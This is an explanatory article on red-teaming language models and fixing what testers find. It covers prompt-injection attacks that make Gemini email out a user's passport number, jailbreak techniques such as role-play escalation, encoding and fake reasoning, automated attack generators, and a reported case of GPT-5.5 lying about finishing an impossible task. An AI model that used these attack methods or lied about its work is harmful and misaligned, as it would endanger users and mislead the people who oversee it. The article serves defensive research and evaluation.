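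More tries narrow the interval. If the team found 30 harmful answers in 500 tries, the rate would still be 6%, but the interval would be about 4% to 8%. Finding none in 50 tries would not rule out the fault, since by the same method the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

The interval accounts only for chance variation between repeated tries of this exact conversation. Real users will express grief in other words, at other lengths and in other languages, and the rate may differ for each. A team with time for 500 tries would usually learn more from trying 50 variations ten times each than from repeating one conversation 500 times, although the simple calculation above would no longer apply to the combined results.

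### Deciding which faults come first

A team usually has more findings than it can fix at once. It can rank them by how bad the harm would be (severity), how often the fault occurs under the conditions that can trigger it (rate), and how many people will encounter those conditions (exposure).

Suppose the wellbeing chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month that resemble the one in the finding. At a rate of 6%, about 600 of them would end in a harmful answer, though the interval allows anything from roughly 100 to 1,700. If a jailbreak produces equally harmful answers in 80% of tries, but only 200 people a month try it, once each, it would lead to 160 harmful answers. The fault that ordinary users encounter takes priority despite its lower rate, because its estimated total is higher and because those users, unlike the attackers, weren't looking for harmful content.

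Attackers, however, can keep trying. If an attack works 6% of the time and each try is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate per try therefore offers little protection when trying again is easy, so for faults that only an attacker would trigger, the team should ask how much time and skill a success would take.

Severity can outweigh the other two factors. A jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon belongs at the top of the list even if very few people would use it, because one successful attack could kill thousands.

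Automated severity labels may not account for how many people a fault could affect. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* bases severity on how fully the target complied and on the category of the attacker's goal, so two faults with the same label could affect ten people or a million. The product team has to estimate that number itself, perhaps from the use of similar products.

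### What stops findings from reaching the people who can fix them

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming, including testers, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. Eleven described testing that began after the product was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem can be expensive and delay the launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

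Another interviewee's team broke into an AI weather-forecasting system, paused the sensors that supplied its data, and produced fake reports of weather disasters. The leaders at first thought the reports might help promote the product, but later they angrily ordered the team to stop the attacks. The interviewee said the defenders had no way to fix the underlying fault.

Red teams also tended to be smaller and more junior than the teams whose work they tested. In one project, six junior testers checked the work of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a fault in the system's basic design will struggle to persuade a senior engineer to rebuild the system.

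Some companies narrowed the exercise so much that it could hardly produce an unwelcome finding. One expert tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would settle for second least, because that was enough to avoid regulators' attention.

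Putting testers and developers in the same team can make findings easier to pass on, and several interviewees both found faults and proposed fixes. But one said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to choose predictable attacks. For part of the exercise, companies could bring in testers who don't know the system and have the regular team follow up on their findings.

Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development and giving them more contact with users. User research can also help testers persuade managers, because a manager who doesn't respond to a description of harm may respond to the prospect of losing customers. For example, one interviewee's survey suggested that older people who once received false information from an AI service were unlikely to trust it again.

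The interviews cannot show how common these problems are because the sample was small, all the participants worked in China, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. But the participants' accounts fit what experts told Ofcom about firms that skip safeguards in their hurry to launch.

Only three of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed worked in industry, so the interviews reveal less about handing over findings. They do show why a product team may find some results hard to use. Nineteen participants tested only single prompts and answers, although harm can develop over a longer conversation. Participants also tended to assess risks to people in general, without specifying which users were at risk. A team making a chatbot for teenagers would have to work out whether such a finding applies to its users.

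Companies could settle some of these disputes before testing starts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red teams adopt practices from cybersecurity, where testers and the organisation they test agree on "rules of engagement" that can limit the attacks and set timelines for disclosure and repairs. If the managers of the weather system had agreed in advance that testers could attack the sensors and that someone would be responsible for each serious finding, they would have found it harder to stop the exercise when it succeeded.

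The company then has to follow up on each finding. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for organisations to track and prioritise problems, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Without these steps, it warns, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

### Whether red teaming is security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every AI risk comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but they could judge only what was public.

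A review of six red-team exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude found that all six uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three resulted in public examples of the harmful behaviour. Companies often gave few details of their fixes and followed no common standard for reporting improvements, so outsiders had difficulty telling whether the problems had gone away. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that such practices support an image of safe and responsible innovation, and asks whether they also influence regulation.

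Red teaming may have led to fixes even though no exercise stopped a release, because a company that finds and repairs a fault before launch has no need to cancel the launch. Later accounts connect particular findings to repairs. After Microsoft's red team found the outdated video software, the product team updated it and isolated it from the network. OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's voice imitation by building safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the voice departs from the approved ones. Even in the six original cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

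The criticism of public reporting has held up better. Google's count of 350 exercises indicates how much work its team did, but readers also need to know how many serious faults the team found and how many Google fixed. In their 2026 review, Feffer, Qian and colleagues still found reports that mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. The retailer's aim of being second least compliant suggests that some exercises are theatre, and such a company could report much the same number of exercises as one that repairs what it finds. To tell the two apart, a regulator or customer would need to see the instructions, the faults with their rates and severity, and the results of testing after the repairs.

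## Choosing and building the fix

The engineer who owns a finding has to decide where to fix the problem. To protect the email assistant from scammers who trick it with hidden text, the product team could retrain the model to ignore such text or add a filter that blocks suspicious messages. It could also stop the assistant from displaying links, or release it only to a small group until the team has a better solution. These fixes differ in how long they take and what they prevent, and a team often needs more than one.

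### Where a team can make the repair

The times in this table are rough, because they depend on the company and the product.

| Place | Speed and cost | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Hours or days, usually cheap | Faults in the code around the model | It leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and components go out of date again |
| Product design | Days early on, months once other features depend on the old design | Any attack that needs the ability the team removed | Users approve requests without reading them, or the team later restores the ability |
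| Filters and standing instructions | Days or weeks, plus computing costs on every request | Known kinds of harmful input and output | Attackers adapt, and harmless requests get blocked |
| Retraining | Weeks or months, expensive | Families of attacks, in every product that uses the model | New attacks get through, and the model may refuse too much |
| Usage policy | Days to write, then staff to enforce it | Misuse by people who follow rules or fear losing their accounts | Determined attackers ignore it |
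| Restricted access | Immediate, but the company loses users | Misuse by people outside the approved group | Attackers steal accounts or lie to get approval |

Faults in ordinary software are the simplest to repair. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the outdated copy of FFmpeg in the video-processing application let a crafted file reach internal systems through server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests that the attacker could not make directly. The product team fixed this without having to change the AI model. It updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and ran the new version in an isolated environment without network access. Isolation is probably the more durable protection, because someone may well find another flaw in FFmpeg, and a file that exploits it will not be able to reach internal systems.

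Changes to a product's design can limit the harm even when an attacker fools the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company tested on Vendy, an AI agent running a vending machine in its office. The attacker got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. A software rule against selling below cost would have blocked both prices, and a rule that only the buyer can cancel an order would have prevented the cancellation. Neither rule requires the model to recognise an attack. They would make the agent less flexible, though, since a shopkeeper sometimes wants to sell old stock at a loss.

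Filters and standing instructions are quicker to add than retraining, but attackers can often get around them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested eight such defences on Google's Gemini 2.0. One filter flagged text that looked statistically unusual. Even when the team set it to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, a high rate for an email product, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three attack methods produced ordinary sentences, which gave the filter little unusual text to flag.

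The most successful defence was a warning to the model not to expose private information, placed after the retrieved email or calendar entry. A description of prompt injection placed earlier in the prompt was much less effective, apparently because of its position. The warning also has a drawback, because people sometimes want an assistant to share private information, such as a passport number that a travel agent needs.

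Some teams keep retraining a filter after it ships. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a 2026 conference talk, describes a filter whose developers use automated attackers to look for harmful prompts that get past it. They retrain it on those prompts and on legitimate ones it blocked. They ship the new version only if it still catches enough attacks and its false alarms stay within a set limit.

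Retraining changes the model itself, so the repair reaches every product that uses the new version. But anyone who downloads a model can undo the repair. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) began their experiment with a public copy of Google's Gemma 4 that someone had modified to remove its refusals.

A usage policy gives the company grounds to close an account but doesn't change the software, so it works only as well as the company's monitoring. Google, for example, uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse after launch. A policy would not help the bereaved user of a wellbeing chatbot who received sleep tips instead of an offer of help, because that user broke no rule.

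Restricted access is most useful when the same answer would help one person but be dangerous if given to another. A security engineer and a criminal can ask identical questions about a software flaw, so a filter can't tell them apart from the text alone. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI describes programmes that let it reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for "trusted defenders" while the public uses the models for other things. A company can also restrict access by delaying release in some places. Google expands its products country by country to allow time for safety work in each language and region, and applies stricter protections to users under 18.

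Teams facing a launch date often start with the fastest repair. A filter can block an attack while the developer retrains the model, but the team should record the filter as temporary and keep the finding open. Otherwise the finding looks resolved, and the engineers who could remove the weakness move on to other work.

### Repairing more than the reported prompt

A red team reports particular prompts and answers, but the weakness behind them will usually produce bad answers to many other prompts. In the wellbeing chatbot's case, the user hinted at self-harm in the second message and asked for help sleeping in the sixth. A filter for the words in that hint would miss a user who gave the same hint in another language and asked about medication instead of sleep. The chatbot would still give too little weight to earlier messages.

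The team first needs to find out which kinds of conversation cause the failure. It can write variants of the original conversation that change one feature at a time, such as the wording of the hint or the number of messages after it. If the chatbot fails only when the hint is many messages back, the team might add a check that reads the whole conversation before each answer. If it fails whenever the hint is indirect, reading the whole conversation won't help, and the team probably needs to retrain the model on indirect hints.

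The team also needs harmless conversations that resemble the harmful ones. Many bereaved people sleep badly and are in no danger, and they should get the sleep tips. Without examples like these, the team could easily build a chatbot that responds to any mention of a death with a crisis hotline number. The team should also keep some conversations of both kinds out of the repair work and use them for retesting, although a small set can miss a fault that still occurs but less often.

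A narrow patch is still worthwhile when a jailbreak is spreading online and the company needs to block it within hours. Some weaknesses cannot be completely fixed. Shi and colleagues write that, by current academic consensus, training alone cannot fully solve a model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs such as prompt injection. The team can still make attacks on such weaknesses harder and require more resources.

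### The Phi-3 break-fix cycle

Microsoft's work on its Phi-3 models, released in April 2024, is an early publicly documented example of turning red-team findings into training data. The models were small and openly available, and the smallest could run on a phone, where Microsoft's own filters could not protect users, so Microsoft had to fix much of what red-teamers found through training. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle with five stages.

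First, the team assembled safety training data, partly from public collections. It then trained the model on this data, mixed with ordinary examples of good answers to keep the model useful. Next, it evaluated several versions for safety and general quality and chose candidates for release. Microsoft's red team, which worked independently of the training team, then attacked those candidates. Finally, the training team used the evaluation results and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses and decide what data it needed next. Microsoft repeated the cycle several times.

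When the red team reported a specific risk, the training team built a dataset for it. Some datasets contained prompts with good answers for the model to imitate. Others paired a better answer with a worse one, and training made the better answer more likely. The team chose whichever format worked better for each risk. It also improved the public datasets, for instance by having GPT-4 rewrite their answers.

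The red team covered four scenarios, which combined two levels of attacker skill with two lengths of conversation.

| Attacker | One message | A conversation of several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks directly for harmful content | GPT-4 plays the user and keeps asking |
| Intermediate | Encodes the same requests, for example in base64, or adds a jailbreak published online | Gets the model to answer "yes" to a series of prompts before the harmful request, or starts innocently and escalates |

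The low-skilled attacker was a typical chatbot user who simply asks for something harmful. The red team automated much of this work with PyRIT and corrected some of its scores by hand. Testers tried the gradual escalations manually. They also ran the same tests on three competing open models, so Microsoft could tell whether Phi-3 was riskier than models people could already download.

After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content than versions without the safety training. Microsoft measured this on prompts its own red team had used, and the same team's findings had shaped the training data. The result is therefore good evidence that Microsoft reduced the problems its testers reported, but much weaker evidence about attacks they had not thought of. It also provides little evidence about ordinary use, since the testers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful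 answers.

A later exercise found one such gap. In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-MoE, a model with better support for languages other than English, and fluent speakers tested it in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages. But when the testers drew it into role-play over several messages, it produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English. The earlier test scenarios had included long conversations, but the training had not removed this weakness.

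### The cost in refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. Microsoft measured both kinds of refusal with XSTest, a public set of 200 prompts that most models should refuse and 250 safe prompts that they should answer. Some of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process, which means stopping a program.

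| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-small failed to refuse 7 of the 200 harmful prompts, while Llama-3 failed to refuse 37. But Phi-3-small refused 66 of the 250 harmless prompts, and Llama-3 refused 6. The better choice depends on the product. A company making a homework helper for young children might accept the extra refusals. Nurses have good reasons to ask about overdoses, so a reference tool that refused about a quarter of their harmless but alarming-sounding questions would probably drive them to a tool with fewer safeguards.

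The trade-off isn't fixed, however. Llama-3 refused more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and far fewer of the harmless ones. A team whose fix makes a model refuse many harmless prompts should therefore try to improve the fix before accepting those refusals as necessary for safety. It helps to set a limit on them before the work starts, because a team that has just fixed a serious fault will be tempted to excuse the side effects.

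One way to reduce over-refusal is to put a harmful request and a similar harmless one in the same training example. Skye and Eam had an OpenAI model write safety training data for their modified Gemma. In one example, a user wants to tell a client that a repair is finished when nobody has started it. The assistant declines, but writes an honest update when the user asks for one instead. Part of each candidate's score came from XSTest, so refusing everything would not have earned a high score.

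### Automated attacks as training data for Gemini

Since Phi-3, developers have automated more of the work of turning attacks into training data. Shi and colleagues describe one of the most detailed public cases, Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 2.5. The team had first found prompt injections by hand, but this was too slow to keep up with new versions of Gemini.

The team simulated conversations in which a user had revealed private information, such as a passport number, and then asked Gemini to summarise an email containing the attacker's instructions. An attack succeeded only if Gemini called its email function to send the correct passport number to the attacker's address. The attacker did not know the number in advance, so the same text had to work across many conversations. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, an attacker could develop highly effective text for less than $10.

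Three automated methods searched for such text. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) generates many rewrites of an attack and keeps developing the most promising. Actor-Critic uses one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed. The team then gave a model the successful attacks as examples and had it write many thousands more for other situations.

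Each attack in the training data also needed a correct answer. The team got these answers by running the model again with the warning about private information and keeping the responses in which the attack failed. A second model checked that each response served the user's original request. Gemini therefore trained on examples in which it ignored the hidden instruction and still summarised the email, which is better than refusing to read it. The team also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's good attempts at tasks.

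The team first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then used the three methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The training data had included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results also show how well the training carried over to a new tool.

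| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points across the six comparisons. Much of the drop came from Beam Search, whose odd-looking fragments nearly stopped working. Attacks in ordinary language were less affected, and TAP's calendar attack still worked 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that testing only the old attacks would have led them to overestimate the model's resistance.

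The team then combined the retrained model with the warning, which cut the success rate of TAP's calendar attack to 6.2%. The warning alone had already limited the same kind of attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this scenario it accounted for most of the reduction and training added a little. Training is still worthwhile because the warning may be suited to a simple test. Each simulated attack needed only one extra function call, and Shi and colleagues expect that defences like the warning could do worse against attacks with several steps.

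The results are also limited because the team used the same three methods to create the training data and to test the model, so the tests provide little evidence about other kinds of attack. The team also tested the model alone, without the additional safeguards in Google's products. It reports no noticeable loss of usefulness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. This is encouraging, but a general chat leaderboard may not show whether an assistant has become too suspicious of ordinary emails.

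### Why more attacks may not make a better defence

An automated attacker can collect thousands of successful prompts that all rely on the same trick. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *PIPETTE* what happens when developers train on such a collection. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

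The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new kinds of attack on both copies. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 test tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or another training method. But the copies in those three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks out of 40, so most of the evidence comes from the first result. The rates also describe known weak spots rather than typical use, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*).

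He and colleagues think the explanation is repetition. Common tricks include announcing that the user's task is complete before giving new instructions, and presenting the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list. Both automated attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

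To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the attacks by technique and scored each collection from 0 to 1 on how well its techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. The researchers' own attacker, which earns an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new technique, reached about 0.6.

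A red team can apply the same idea without special software by grouping its findings by technique before anyone trains a model on them. If 900 of 1,000 successful attacks rely on the claim that the user's task is finished, engineers should probably train on only a fraction of those 900 and spend the time saved looking for other techniques.

The study also measured how the training affected ordinary tasks. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to copy recorded correct actions, the share of ordinary tasks it completed with no attack present fell from 40% to about 16%. An agent that gives up whenever an email contains an instruction is hard to hijack but of little use. PIPETTE, the researchers' full system, trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. With it, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before. In tests on three models, attackers who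 could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

### Training against an attacker that keeps improving

By July 2026, OpenAI was using automated attackers to train its main models. It trained the latest attacker, GPT-Red, alongside varied defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, earlier attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones, which should reduce the repetition that He and colleagues observed. In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

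An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", named after the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. They work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's attacks. The fix applies to the whole class of attack, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may still get through.

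OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. Like Microsoft's 75%, this figure comes from the attacker that supplied the training data, and the Gemini results show how much a newly adapted attack can change the success rate. OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection is probably a better guide. GPT-5.6 Sol failed there one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI says it tested for over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but gives no refusal rates to compare with those for Phi-3.

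This kind of repair takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, the company separately used over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model cannot do this. It benefits from the developer's training when it switches to a newer version, but it has to handle most of its own findings through product design, filters and access controls.

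## Checking that the fix works

Once engineers have built a fix, testers can rerun the attack that the red team reported, try variants of it, use prompts the engineers have never seen, or ask someone who knows how the fix works to get past it. The later tests in that list take more work and give better evidence.

### Kinds of retest

The wellbeing chatbot from the earlier example gave a bereaved user harmful answers in 3 of 50 tries. Rerunning that exact conversation is the easiest retest and should come first, because a fix that fails it has to go back to the engineers. But even 50 new tries with no harmful answers are weaker evidence than they look. If the fix had changed nothing and the three failures fell at random among the 100 tries, all three would land in the first 50 about 12% of the time. Teams also retest conversations because they went wrong, so some will do better the second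 time by luck alone. Running the old and new versions side by side, with the same settings and several hundred tries each, gives stronger evidence.

Testing the model on variants of the red-team prompt shows whether the fix addresses the underlying weakness. But the engineers probably used similar variants to build the fix, so the model may have learned to handle little beyond those variants.

Unseen prompts guard against that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the model follows company policy on cybersecurity requests, using data that does not overlap with its training data. Some prompts came from real conversations with identifying details removed, and OpenAI generated others to cover situations that rarely occur in real use. On the generated prompts, compliance rose slightly, from 97.3% for GPT-5.4 to 97.5% for GPT-5.5. On the real conversations it fell from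 96.4% to 92.8%, which means that the share of non-compliant answers doubled. A team with only generated prompts would have reported a small improvement. (OpenAI chose difficult cases for both sets, so neither figure describes ordinary use.)

The hardest retest is a new attack by someone who knows about the fix. Google found with Gemini 2.5 that new attacks can succeed far more often than old ones. The organisers should tell the attacker what changed, allow repeated attempts, and record how much time and skill each successful attack required.

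Experts at the UK AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that its launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate external campaigns. This retest of known attacks does not show whether another six hours of work would have produced a new one. Teams should check early that outside testers have the version that will ship, and leave them time for a second attempt.

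### What 300 clean tries prove

Suppose a team runs 300 independent tries after a fix and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. At any higher rate, the team would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives approximately this upper limit.

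If the product receives a million requests of the same kind, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. This is an upper limit, and the test cannot rule out any lower number, including zero.

| Tries with no failures | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in a million relevant requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | up to 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |

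(These limits put the whole 5% chance of error on one side, because the team only wants to know how high the rate could be. The two-sided method used earlier for the wellbeing chatbot gives slightly higher limits, such as 1.2% for 300 tries.)

If a failure is tolerable only once in a million requests, the team would need about three million tries without a failure to show that the fix meets that limit. Limiting the harm through the product's design would usually be better than trying to prove such a low rate.

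The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the test prompts resemble the requests the product will receive. Running 30 conversations ten times each doesn't give 300 independent tries, because the model may handle one conversation well every time and another badly every time.

Attackers break both assumptions. They search for prompts that work, keep them and share them. If one phrasing in a million gets past the fix, a sample of 300 random prompts would almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users would hit it about once in a million requests. But once an attacker finds the phrasing and posts it online, thousands of people can use it, and it may work for all of them. The limit of 10,000 failures then no longer holds. The universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every request in the set, no matter how rarely an average prompt would have got through.

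For attacks, a team learns more from how much effort a success takes than from an average failure rate. For example, it could report that skilled testers with full knowledge of the safeguards failed to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. This doesn't prove the safeguards are secure, since someone else may succeed with a little more time, but it indicates how much effort an attacker may need.

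### Looking for damage elsewhere

A fix can pass every retest and still make the product worse. The most familiar side effect is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. People whose work the fix might affect can help write requests that test for this. For example, OpenAI asked a group of cybersecurity advisers where its safeguards might hinder defenders. They advised that much authorised research into software flaws should remain available when it involves the researcher's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory set-up. Test prompts could cover each of these cases.

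Teams should score harmful and harmless requests separately, because helping attackers and turning away legitimate users require opposite fixes. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests mix forbidden and legitimate requests, and the GPT-5.5 system card gives only one policy compliance figure for each set of prompts. When compliance on real conversations fell to 92.8%, readers could not tell whether GPT-5.5 was helping more attackers or refusing more defenders.

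Quality is harder to check, because scores can rise without the answers getting better. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and the older GPT-5 scored 63.1. But GPT-5.1's answers were about 45% longer, and longer answers have more chances to satisfy the scoring criteria. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. A team checking for side effects with only the raw score would have missed this drop.

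Old faults can also come back or get worse in behaviour that nobody meant to change. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a version of GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Over the same period, OpenAI's score for avoiding accidental destruction of data improved from 86% to 90%. A team that retests only what it set out to fix will miss changes like the increase in lying.

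### Turning a finding into a permanent test

A team runs a regression test on every new version to catch a fault that returns. To make one from a finding, the team starts with the recorded steps and writes variants of them, along with harmless counterparts. It then writes a scoring rule that a colleague could apply without having seen the original fault, and sets the number of tries and the failure rate that will stop a release. Finally, it should check that the old, faulty version fails the test, because a pass would mean that the test doesn't detect the fault.

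OpenAI runs a regression test for known prompt injections hidden in content that a model reads through its connections to other services. The share of attacks that models resisted rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 99.8% for GPT-5.4, then fell to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. With that drop, the failure rate rose from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 27. OpenAI reports the figure without explaining it. A regression test can only detect a decline, and someone still has to find the cause and decide whether it matters.

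A score sometimes falls because the test is flawed. GPT-5.5's score on hateful content fell from 94.3% to 86.8%, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, a task its policies allow. If engineers had trained the model to raise that score, they would have taught it to refuse legitimate translations.

Regression tests lose value as evidence over time. Engineers train models on the test prompts or similar ones, so high scores increasingly reflect that training. Even without such training, a company that picks whichever candidate version scores best will gradually favour versions that happen to suit the test. Once every version scores near 100%, the company can no longer use the test to tell which is better.

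OpenAI has replaced several tests for this last reason. Its standard tests of forbidden content became "relatively saturated", so it built harder ones around real conversations in which its existing models still answered badly. Before GPT-5.4, it swapped its jailbreak benchmark for one drawn from red-team exercises, in which the attacker adapts and escalates over several messages. For self-harm and other mental health risks, it now uses simulated users who react to what the model says, and it scores every reply, not just the last one. GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable reply 93.7% of the time in the self-harm conversations, down from 97.7% for GPT-5.4. Unlike a single prompt, this kind of test could catch the fault in the wellbeing chatbot, which forgets an early hint.

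The old tests are still worth running, because a sudden failure on one is a useful warning. But to judge how safe the product is, a team needs recent prompts that nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions.

### Reporting results before and after mitigation

A test score taken only after a fix doesn't show how much the fix contributed. A model that never gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent might refuse reliably, or it might not know the chemistry. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report test results for the model with and without its mitigations.

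The result without mitigations estimates the harm that could follow if someone stole the model, retrained it or found a reliable jailbreak. The result with mitigations estimates what an attacker can get from the product as offered. Both probably underestimate the danger, since testers may not draw out everything the model can do or find every jailbreak. Together, the two results lead to four different decisions.

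| Without mitigations | With mitigations | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to offer online or publish for download |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but a more capable successor will need better mitigations |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses dangerous requests | May be safe online with restrictions, if the company protects the model from theft and retraining |
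| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form without stronger mitigations |

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to four models. They had no access to versions without mitigations, so they estimated what each model knew by asking harmless-looking questions about dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these, and each of the others with fewer than 15%. Neither test alone would have separated o1 from all the other models, because it fell in the same group as GPT-4o on knowledge and the same group as the other two on compliance. The researchers chose their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance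 only to illustrate the method, so the results don't establish that any of these models was safe.

Their early 2025 survey found that few companies reported results both with and without mitigations. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons knowledge but didn't define the term or report results with mitigations. Google reported only results with mitigations for Gemini 1.5, although customers could remove the model's refusals by retraining it on data they chose. Meta published one sentence on whether Llama 3.1 would help someone make such weapons and didn't state which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators, including the UK institute, mostly tested models with mitigations in place, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

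Reporting results both with and without mitigations raises practical problems. A company may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, and would then have to build a version without mitigations just for testing. Attackers could also use detailed results to choose which models to target. Bowen and colleagues accept some secrecy, and propose that companies at least publish whether a model crossed a stated threshold and give the details to government institutes. That seems a fair compromise, though it leaves the public relying on those institutes.

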